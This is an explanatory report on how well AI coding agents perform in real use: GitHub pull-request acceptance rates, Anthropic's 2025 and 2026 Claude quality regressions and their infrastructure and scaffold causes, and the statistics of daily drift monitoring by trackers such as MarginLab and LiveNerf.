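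Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request under human supervision, and tasks that take people longer count for more. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Because the measures differ, the figure can't be used to compare the performance of Anthropic's agents with that of OpenAI's.

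### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Open-source projects publicly record which changes they accept. The AIDev dataset includes many of these decisions, with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026). The dataset covers five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

Studies of the dataset usually treat merged pull requests as accepted and those closed without merging as rejected. They leave out pull requests that are still open, as *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) explains. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that popular projects, those with at least 500 GitHub stars, had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents, or 61%. *VeeReview* cites a study in which projects rejected 46% of agents' fixes, the type of work most like SWE-bench's tasks.

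*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. A second study compared pull requests that the same developers made with and without Claude Code in the same projects. Those made with Claude Code were also accepted less often, so weaker developers using the agent can't explain the gap.

Acceptance also varies with the kind of change. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives these rates for four kinds:

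| Kind of pull request | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Chores, such as routine maintenance | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

In the same study, projects accepted 77.9% of pull requests from Codex and 68.0% of those from Copilot. Codex also came first in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), ahead of Cursor at 67%, Claude Code at 66% and Copilot at 45%. Copilot's rate differs by 23 points between the two studies, probably because they selected or averaged the pull requests differently. A buyer therefore can't reliably compare agents using rates from different studies.

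How much the kind of task matters also varies by platform. In Android projects, *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that every translation or other localisation change succeeded, compared with 88% of user interface changes and 75% of fixes. In iOS projects, the kind of change made little difference.

### How users' choices affect acceptance rates

Every agent on SWE-bench gets the same tasks, but on GitHub people decide which agent gets which task. If developers mostly give one agent documentation and another new features, the first will look better even if the two are equally good. Suppose both have the acceptance rates in the table. An agent whose work is 70% documentation and 30% features would have an overall rate of 77%, while one with 20% documentation and 80% features would have a rate of 69%. This eight-point difference is almost as large as the one between Codex and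 Copilot.

Comparing agents on the same kind of task removes some of this bias. Codex still had the highest acceptance rate for most kinds of task, so the mix of documentation and feature tasks cannot fully explain its lead. But two feature requests can differ greatly in difficulty, and developers who know an agent's weaknesses will avoid giving it the harder one.

Developers also choose which attempts other people see. If one developer discards three bad attempts before opening a pull request and another submits the first attempt, the first developer's agent will look more reliable. The number of reviews also differs between agents, averaging 4.94 for Copilot's pull requests and 1.39 for Codex's. Copilot's pull requests may have had more problems, or its users may have opened them at an earlier stage or in stricter projects.

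Whether an agent's fix is accepted depends heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) grouped agents' fixes for slow software by how often the project had accepted agents' work before. Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of the new fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. No property of the fix that the study measured made as large a difference.

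Projects new to a particular agent accepted 37% of its fixes, compared with 70% in projects that had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests. The projects with more experience may be less strict, but their developers may also have learned which tasks suit the agent. If they have, the higher rate reflects a real benefit that a new customer would not get at first.

Pull requests can be rejected even when the code is correct. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which the main reasons for rejection included abandonment by reviewers and duplication of other work, as well as failed builds and tests. Acceptance also does not prove that the code was good, particularly if nobody checked whether it achieved its purpose.

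The 61% acceptance rate in popular projects is close to some agents' 2025 scores on Verified, but this is not evidence that the scores were accurate forecasts, because users chose the tasks and could revise a pull request after comments. METR's maintainers judged first attempts at fixed tasks and accepted only about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests.

### From accepted code to released software

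Accepted code is only one step towards a product. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reviews studies of what happens before and after a developer saves a change. In three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers, AI assistance increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. This differs from METR's first result, but the experiments covered other developers and counted completed tasks, whereas METR measured the time taken on tasks fixed in advance.

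A study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, also cited by Bhati, estimated that autonomous agents increased the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Someone still has to review, test and combine the changes, and this work did not speed up as much as writing the code. Developers may also have split the same work into more commits, in which case the 180% figure would overstate the increase in output.

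In the SWE-chat sessions, which supplied RealSWE's short requests, only 44% of agent-written code survived into users' commits. Users corrected, interrupted or otherwise objected to the agent in 44% of turns. SWE-bench checks only whether the code passes hidden tests, so an agent's score can rise a lot without a similar increase in finished software.

### What deployed agents do, and how teams test them

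In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) looked beyond programming. From April to November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, including 86 whose systems were in use or being piloted. These systems covered 26 fields, most commonly technology, finance and corporate services.

Sixteen of the 20 teams in the interviews had their agents follow predefined sequences of steps instead of letting them plan freely. One agent, which prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. Another agent helps engineers investigate faults in live systems, but it can only write reports, not change anything.

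In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. SWE-bench and GAIA tasks can take far more steps with no help, so the benchmarks test more independence than most of these companies gave their agents. An agent that makes a mistake on step 40 would fail a benchmark task but might work well in a product where a person checks every fifth step.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set of their own with expected answers and used user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a system. The other five had built tests for their own work, for example from old support tickets. Among the 31 survey respondents who answered a question about testing methods, 74% had people check the output, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, the margin of error for the 74% is about 15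 percentage points.

Pan and colleagues found that public benchmarks often did not match the work teams needed their agents to do. Some teams had customers with their own tools and procedures, so one test could not cover them all. Other teams had to wait to find out whether their agent had made a mistake. The insurance agent's developers learned of some mistakes only when a payment failed to arrive or a patient's approval came late. GAIA avoids this delay because its answers can be checked quickly.

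Some teams also kept older models running because the prompts and procedures they had built around those models broke with newer ones. A model with a higher benchmark score could therefore make an existing product worse until the team adapted the product to it.

The survey probably overrepresents certain kinds of company, because the researchers found participants largely through professional networks and events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. It also predates the models of 2026, which can work alone for much longer, so its percentages may be out of date. But better models do not eliminate slow feedback or differences between customers.

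### No correlation between scores and results in use

None of these field studies correlates SWE-bench or GAIA scores with results in use across several agents. They show that agents became more useful while scores rose, but not whether a higher-scoring agent will do better in a given company. There is even less evidence for GAIA than for SWE-bench, because most of the field data concern programming.

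The GitHub data cannot easily fill this gap. AIDev covers only five agents, and a correlation across five points must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. An agent's name also does not identify a single benchmark result, because all the products have changed over time and Cursor, for example, lets users choose among models.

A better study would fix the version of each agent, record its benchmark score, and assign a company's incoming tasks to the agents at random. Reviewers would then judge the work without knowing which agent had done it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%, the company would need nearly 400 tasks for each agent. Comparing ten agents would take almost 4,000 tasks, and the providers might replace several of the models before the study was finished.

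## Two declines in Claude's quality that internal tests missed

An agent can also get worse while its name stays the same. Claude's answers got worse for some users in August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026. Each time, six to seven weeks passed between the first fault and Anthropic's full explanation, and users' complaints alerted the company before its own tests did. Anthropic described both episodes in detail, but outsiders cannot inspect its servers or test results to check these accounts.

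### August and September 2025: three faults in the servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the machines and software that run Claude. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a context window of one million tokens, where shorter requests got worse answers. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

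About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. Even a small share of requests can reach that many people. If each message had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 45 messages would be

1 − 0.992⁴⁵ = 0.30

In fact the messages were not independent, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. One developer could therefore get poor responses repeatedly while a colleague noticed no problem. Misdirected requests were much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

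The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

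In the blog post *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a status notice in which Anthropic said it had withdrawn a faulty update for Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours. The dates match those of the corrupted output. If it was the same fault, it continued to affect Sonnet 4 users for five days after Anthropic had dealt with it on Opus 4.1.

The third fault affected how Claude's next token was chosen. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random from the most probable. Suppose that, while writing a program, the model gives "return" a probability of 90%, "yield" 6% and "print" 4%. If the software loses "return" from the list, it will pick "yield" 60% of the time and "print" 40%, and the code will probably be wrong even though the model made no mistake.

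Anthropic had seen a similar problem in December 2024, when it found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the calculation could then give different tokens the highest probability. Anthropic added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler fault that affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. After the workaround was removed, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

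The fault came and went depending on how many requests the chip was processing together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), still listed some Sonnet 4 requests as affected on 9 September, but engineers could never reproduce the fault on that model.

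### Why Anthropic's checks did not find the server faults

Anthropic normally tests such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and releases them to a small group first. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and did not detect the decline users were reporting.

Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. If an agent writes a line with a syntax error, for example, it gets an error message when it runs the code and can correct the line. The task still counts as passed, but the user has waited longer and paid for more tokens.

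Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not sent as feedback, so the engineers could not simply look up the bad answers people were describing online.

The three faults overlapped, which made the complaints hard to interpret. Users of different models saw different symptoms at different times, and many saw none. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not at first connect them to a routine change it had made to its servers that day.

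### March and April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the second decline to three changes in the scaffold and its settings rather than to a fault in the model. The changes affected Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork and a toolkit developers use to build their own agents. Customers who sent requests directly to the model from their own software were unaffected.

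On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The company's tests did show slightly worse results at medium effort, but waits were much shorter on most tasks, and Anthropic decided the trade-off was worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April.

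Anthropic had announced the lower setting in a message inside the program, and Claude Code users could switch back. Most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers who used Cowork or the desktop version of Claude could not change it. Individual subscribers may also have received the fix late. According to VentureBeat, the 7 April changelog lists business customers and people who pay by use or through a cloud company, but not individual subscribers.

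### Reasoning that disappeared after a break

On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of each recent conversation, but delete it after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after that has to wait while the servers process the whole conversation again, which also uses up some of their allowance.

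This can be expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in which a user returns after an hour to a 900,000-token conversation. To reduce this cost, Claude Code was meant to delete older reasoning just once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again on every later turn, keeping only the latest block.

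Suppose a developer resumes a session after lunch, and the agent works out that it must keep an old function because another service still calls it. Two turns later, that reasoning has been deleted, so the agent can see the function but not its reason for keeping it, and may remove it as unused. Users complained of this kind of forgetfulness, and of repetition and odd choices of tools. Repeatedly deleting the reasoning also meant that the conversation no longer matched the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users used up their allowances faster than expected.

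A test that starts every task in a new session and finishes it without an hour's pause can never trigger this fault, no matter how often it runs. The change passed human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also hid the fault, one on internal servers and one that affected most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

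Anthropic calls resumed sessions a "corner case". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) writes that he had 11 of them open when he read this, and estimates that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. He is only one developer, but programmers often leave work and return to it, so resuming sessions is probably more common than Anthropic assumed in its tests.

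### An instruction to write less

Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make it briefer. The instruction told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, saw no sign of harm, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

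By then Anthropic was investigating complaints. Its engineers removed lines from the prompt and used a broader set of evaluations than before to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic does not name the evaluation, say how many tasks it had, or specify whether 3% means percentage points or a share of the original score. Anyone who tests many prompt lines on many evaluations will find some drops of this size by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the same drop, but the evidence for harm is still weaker than for the deleted reasoning, where the error in the code is plain.

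### The six causes side by side

| Cause | Who was affected | Time until the fix | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days from 5 August 2025 | Investigation after user reports |
| Corrupted output | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 8 days from 25 August 2025 | Investigation after user reports |
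| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 9 days for Haiku 3.5 and 17 for Opus 3, from 26 August 2025 | Investigation, then user reports about Opus 3 |
| Lower reasoning effort | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | 34 days from 4 March 2026 | User feedback |
| Deleted reasoning | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 sessions resumed after an hour | 15 days from 26 March 2026 | User reports |
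| Instruction to write less | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 4 days from 16 April 2026 | Broader evaluations during the investigation |

The 30 days for misdirected requests end when Anthropic first released the fix. The fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud until 16 September, and it had still not fully reached Amazon's cloud when Anthropic published its report.

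Of the six problems, Anthropic found only the instruction to write less through a test, which it ran because users had complained. That instruction was also in place for the shortest time, which may be partly luck, since the investigation was already under way when Anthropic released it.

Anthropic has not published enough data to tell which episode did more damage. For the 2025 episode, it published the share of requests that were misdirected, but not how much worse the answers were. For the 2026 episode, it did not publish how many sessions or users were affected.

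In 2025 Anthropic began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the first complaints. In 2026 it began in early March, within days of the first change, but the full explanation took 50 days, compared with 43 in 2025. Both reports mention that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary user feedback.

### Outside evidence on the 2026 decline

The most detailed outside analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD. On 2 April she posted a study of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to VentureBeat, it showed Claude reasoning less, stopping early more often and editing code before reading enough of it.

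The study has weaknesses. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a copy posted by benvanik, includes a note that Claude wrote the analysis from the user's data and that only summaries survive for January, the last good month. The analysis links the decline to an update of 12 February that hid Claude's reasoning from the session files. Cherny, posting as bcherny on a copy of the forum Hacker News, objected that this update changed only what users could see. If so, hidden reasoning could look like missing reasoning in the files. His objection does not apply to the tool calls, which stayed visible, so the shift from reading to editing is better evidence than the estimates of reasoning depth.

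InfoQ notes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's study closely match Anthropic's three causes. But the decline in the study began in February, and the earliest of the three changes came in March. Cherny mentioned another change, on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 began to set the length of its own reasoning. After reading five sessions that users had sent in, Cherny wrote that this feature seemed to give some turns too little reasoning. All five sessions had run at high effort, and the turns in which Claude made up facts, such as a version number, had no reasoning. Anthropic's report of 23 April does not list this change among the causes, so its list may be incomplete.

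Other evidence of a decline that spring is weaker than it first appears. On 12 April BridgeBench's operators announced that Opus 4.6's score on their test for made-up answers had fallen by 15 points, but the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. An outside researcher quoted by VentureBeat pointed out that the score on the six shared tasks had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

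Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but she does not give the firm's method or sample. She also cites the firm Veracode, which found security flaws in 52% of coding tasks by Opus 4.7, 51% by Opus 4.1 and 50% by Sonnet 4.5. These figures are nearly equal and compare different models, so they are not evidence that Claude Code got worse during March.

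Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raises the possibility that people had got used to Claude and begun to notice its flaws. This may explain some complaints, but it cannot explain the deleted reasoning, which was a real fault with a known start and end.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude on purpose because it was short of computing power. The company denies ever doing this. It admitted to Nolan that demand had strained its systems, and two of the three changes reduced the computing needed for each user. On 26 March, the day it shipped the faulty deletion, it also began to count peak-time use more heavily against subscribers' limits. A subscriber whose allowance ran out early that week could not have known whether the deletion or the new way of counting was responsible. The outside analyses do not show that Anthropic deliberately reduced quality,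 but they could not rule it out.

Anthropic was slow to tell users what it knew. It fixed the deletion fault on 10 April. The next day, an employee wrote that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about Claude's quality. When Axios asked about the complaints that week, Anthropic referred it to a post from 6 March about the effort setting. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, and that a careful report weeks later cannot replace it. A team that had known about the fault in early April could have avoided it by starting new sessions.

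### What a SWE-bench-style test could have caught

The chance that a SWE-bench-style test would have found the misdirected requests depends on when and where it ran. Take an agent that normally passes 75% of the tasks. If 0.8% of its sessions went to the wrong servers and every one of them failed, the pass rate would drop by

0.008 × 75 = 0.6 points

which is far too little to notice on 500 tasks. In the worst hour, with 16% misdirected, the drop could have reached 12 points. A large test would have shown that, but only on the live servers and at the right time. A test on separate servers would have shown nothing at any hour.

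Benchmarks can reveal serious faults in the software that runs a model. *Ekka* (2026), a study of 70 reported faults in such software, found that the most common symptom was text that looked normal but scored lower on standard benchmarks. But a benchmark could miss Claude's corrupted output, because an agent that repairs its own syntax errors still passes. A simple search for unexpected characters would have been faster and cheaper than running a benchmark. Finding the compiler fault would have required tests with many different numbers of simultaneous requests, or a direct comparison of the fast method with an exact one.

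The lower reasoning effort is the easiest of the six for a benchmark to measure, if the test uses the default setting. Anthropic's published SWE-bench scores from June 2026 used the highest setting, and a score measured that way would not have changed when the default did. No benchmark could have shown whether users would accept slightly worse code for a shorter wait.

Such a test could also have detected the effect of the instruction to write less, but only if the test was large. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that an outside tracker running 50 coding tasks a day can detect a change of about 14 points in a day, or 2.3 points with 1,400 runs. Several weeks of small tests without a visible drop are therefore weak evidence that a prompt does no harm.

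SWE-bench could not have detected the deleted reasoning, because each task starts in a new session. To detect it, a test would have to pause a half-finished task for more than an hour, or set the program's clock forward, and then continue for several turns. Other agents have similar faults. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examined bug reports from four projects, including OpenAI's Codex. The largest group, with 108 reports, was silent errors, where the agent seems to work normally but the result is wrong. These errors can be hard to reproduce because they may depend on a long conversation and a particular sequence of steps.

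Tests would detect more problems if they recorded resource use as well as passes. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tracks successive versions of coding agents' scaffolds. In one example, an update with a change of over 14,000 lines passed all its automated checks, but the agent then used far more resources without solving more tasks. A pass rate alone would have shown no difference. In Claude Code's case, a rise in tokens per task could have pointed to the cache problem if the test had included resumed sessions.

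### Whether the remedies worked

After the first episode, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run them continuously on the servers users rely on. It also promised better tools for investigating user feedback without compromising privacy. It added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method of choosing tokens with an exact one.

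The 2026 episode is a partial test of these measures. When complaints began, Anthropic could confirm immediately that its servers were working. Better monitoring may explain this, although the company does not say so. But the faults this time were in the scaffold, which server checks do not cover. The evaluations of the new prompt were again not sensitive enough.

In April 2026, Anthropic made further promises:

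- More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code instead of a test version.
- Every change to the standing prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with separate tests of individual lines.
- Changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually, after a longer trial period.
- Its automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. In a trial on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the error when it had this extra code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

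Using the public version addresses one reason staff missed the deletion fault, but staff also need to leave sessions and come back to them, as customers do. The trial of the code reviewer covered a single case in which the engineers already knew there was an error, so it does not show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary changes.

Later incidents leave the question open. On 22 April 2026, a new fault lowered the quality of some answers for customers who required a set format. Anthropic fixed it in about ten hours, according to *Incident History*, a copy of its status log. The 2025 server faults lasted much longer, from 8 to 30 days, but the log entry does not record how the company found the new fault, and badly formatted answers may be easier to spot than slightly worse code.

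One user reported that wording about brevity remained in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the instruction. InfoQ treats the user's success with a workaround as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround dealt with five problems at once, so its success is not evidence about the brevity wording in particular.

Users were still complaining in a forum discussion from around September 2026, *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?*, which described another decline, but Anthropic has confirmed no fault that matches it. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, reports an unexplained week-long dip while Opus 4.7 was in use, though he sells a service that helps customers switch between models. The status page gives limited help in judging such reports. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026),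 a notice from 27 November, concerns requests that returned errors, which users see at once. A fault that makes answers slightly worse may never get a notice unless somebody first proves it exists. Anthropic could make its remedies easier to judge by publishing the results of the continuous tests it promised in 2025.

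## Monitoring deployed agents for drift

Outsiders cannot inspect a provider's servers, but they can give an agent the same tasks every day and track the pass rate. MarginLab, which says it has no ties to the developers of leading models, started doing this with Claude Code after Anthropic reported its server faults in September 2025. Companies that deploy an agent can also look for signs of trouble in their users' sessions.

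### MarginLab's daily test of Claude Code

MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro each day, using the ordinary program instead of a custom scaffold. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the dashboard shows daily, weekly and monthly pass rates, as well as tokens, cost, running time and tool calls. In *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, qwesr123 notes that the tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code. A drop in the pass rate can therefore come from the model, the servers or the scaffold, as it can for a customer.

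In January 2026, the tracker reported a statistically significant decline in the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.5, from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 runs. A member of the Claude Code team replied in a public discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the scaffold on 26 January and removed it on 28 January.

That fault may explain only part of the decline. A four-point drop over 655 runs is about 26 lost passes. The fault was present on at most three days, or 150 runs, so it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by about 17 points to account for all 26. That is possible, but chance or another cause may have contributed.

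The baseline is higher than the 51.4% that CAIS measured for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. The choice of tasks, the scaffold or chance could explain the difference. The difference matters little here because MarginLab compares the agent only with its own earlier results. Faulty tasks in the benchmark are also less of a problem, since a task that no agent can pass fails every day.

### What 50 runs a day can detect

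At a pass rate of 58%, the 95% margin of error for one day is

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/50) = 0.137

or about 14 points either way. A day at 46% and a day at 70% are both compatible with an unchanged agent. Even a real drop of 14 points would trigger an alarm only about half the time, because chance is as likely to hide part of the drop as to exaggerate it. A drop has to reach about 20 points before the tracker has an 80% chance of detecting it in a day.

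Smaller drops take longer to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ between two independent sets of runs, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

runs. Starting from 58%, this gives:

| Drop in points | Runs in each set | Days for each set at 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 390 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,550 | 31 |
| 3 | 4,300 | 86 |
| 1 | 38,000 | 770 |

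All six Claude faults described earlier lasted less than 86 days, so a 3-point drop caused by any of them would probably have ended before a tracker of this size could confirm it.

The January alert was a borderline case. If the 58% baseline is treated as exact, the margin of error for 655 runs is 3.8 points, slightly less than the observed drop of 4. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the margin for the difference would be 5.4 points and the drop would not be significant.

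More runs would help, but they are expensive. One of SWE-bench's creators suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. The tracker's operator estimated that 50 runs would cost $100 to $150 at standard prices, so the suggested schedule would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription.

A fault that affects only some sessions is even harder to find. If it affects a fraction f of sessions and lowers their success rate by d points, the average falls by f × d. For example, a fault that hits 10% of sessions and cuts their success rate from 58% to 28% lowers the average by

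0.1 × 30 = 3 points

and would take months to confirm, although the affected customers would get less than half as many good results. Tessl (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the three Claude Code changes that spring affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

Separating the affected sessions makes drift much easier to detect. Finding a 30-point drop takes only about 40 runs before it and 40 after. A company can look for such drops by recording each session's server, software version and settings, and whether the user resumed an old conversation. It must then allow for the extra false alarms from comparing many groups.

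### How repeating the same tasks helps

The calculations so far treat every run as a new random task. If the tasks stay the same, differences in difficulty cancel out and only results that change between runs add noise. In Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, researchers at Amazon use McNemar's test, which also compares agents on a leaderboard, to compare a model with an altered version of itself. If the model has not become better or worse, the standard error of the difference between two sets of N results is

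SE = √(share of results that change/N)

If accuracy is 50% and 10% of the results change, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1/N). The formula for independent tasks gives √(0.5/N), which is 2.2 times as large. Agents' results probably change more often than those of models that answer single questions. If 20% of an agent's results changed between two ordinary days, MarginLab would need about 1,700 runs in each period to detect a 3-point drop. That would take 35 days, instead of the 86 days required under the formula for independent tasks, but the conclusion would apply only to the 50 tasks tested.

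Kübler and colleagues tested their method on models that had been compressed to run faster. When they first ran an unaltered Llama model twice on 25,282 questions, about 1.3% of its results changed between right and wrong. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy. One form of compression changed 8.7% of the results but caused no overall loss. Another changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which their method clearly detected. Counting changed results is therefore not enough to detect a loss of accuracy, because answers that become right may offset those that become wrong.

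Questions whose results never change make a test more expensive without adding information. The Amazon team asked a model each of 12,032 questions ten times, with some randomness, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Leaving these out nearly halved the test, and the remaining questions still showed 86% to 89% of the changes that two kinds of compression caused.

This advice suits small declines that mostly affect borderline tasks. A sudden fault may be easier to see on tasks the agent normally passes, which Anthropic recommends keeping for this purpose. If an agent passes each of 50 easy tasks 99% of the time, four or more failures in one day would occur by chance about once in 600 days. With a fault that made a tenth of the normal passes fail, the agent would fail at least four tasks on about 80% of days. On tasks with a 58% pass rate, the same fault would lower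 the score by about 6 points, well within normal daily noise. A tracker can include both kinds of task and analyse them separately.

### False alarms from daily checks

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm on one day in 20 when nothing has changed. Over 30 independent daily checks, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

or 79%. Half of these alarms would be apparent improvements, but that still leaves about nine false declines a year. Checking weekly and monthly averages too adds further chances for error, although these overlap with the daily results.

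One remedy is to make the threshold stricter by dividing the 5% by 30 checks. This keeps the chance of a false alarm in a month below about 5%, but a single day's score would then have to move by about 22 points instead of 14. Another is to do a large set of new runs after an alarm, before announcing a decline. The runs have to be new because the earlier results may have triggered the alarm by chance. Tracking the cumulative shortfall from the baseline can also help detect small, lasting declines, since random daily changes tend to cancel out.

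### A month of Claude Opus 5.5

LiveNerf, an open-source project, set its threshold and comparison periods in advance. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports that the project tested Claude Opus 5.5 four times on each of 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. The model always passed or always failed about 97% of them. LiveNerf kept 78 that the model sometimes got right and added 12 as a control.

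It began daily runs about two and a half days after the model's release:

| Measure | First ten days (baseline) | Second ten days | Third ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer length (median tokens) | 588 | 606 | 594 |
| Correct answers | 58.4% | 59.2% | 57.1% |
| Difference from the baseline | none | 0.7 points higher | 1.5 points lower |

Neither change was statistically significant. Each period contained 780 answers. The formula for independent questions would give the change a standard error of 2.5 points, but repeating the same questions reduced it to 1.8. Even so, LiveNerf could not reliably detect a decline smaller than about 6.6 points over ten days.

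NinjaHawk also tested the method by deliberately lowering the model's reasoning effort. At medium effort, accuracy fell by 4.2 points (±3.9) and output tokens fell by 26%. At low effort, accuracy fell by 8.3 points (±4.5) and tokens fell by 62%. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points (±6.3) and tokens by about 23%. In a test of that size, accuracy could not reliably distinguish the two models. Token counts showed the change more clearly, though a model that uses fewer tokens may simply be more efficient.

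Choosing borderline questions also brought in flawed ones. A review of 80 questions found eight answers in the key that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. NinjaHawk left the flawed questions in because changing the test halfway through would have made the periods harder to compare.

LiveNerf uses a fixed version of Claude Code, whereas MarginLab uses the latest. A fixed version makes it easier to attribute a change to the model or its servers. But a fixed version would probably have missed the January fault, which came with a change to the scaffold. A company could run the two versions side by side to find out both whether its product has got worse and why.

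### Changes that are not declines

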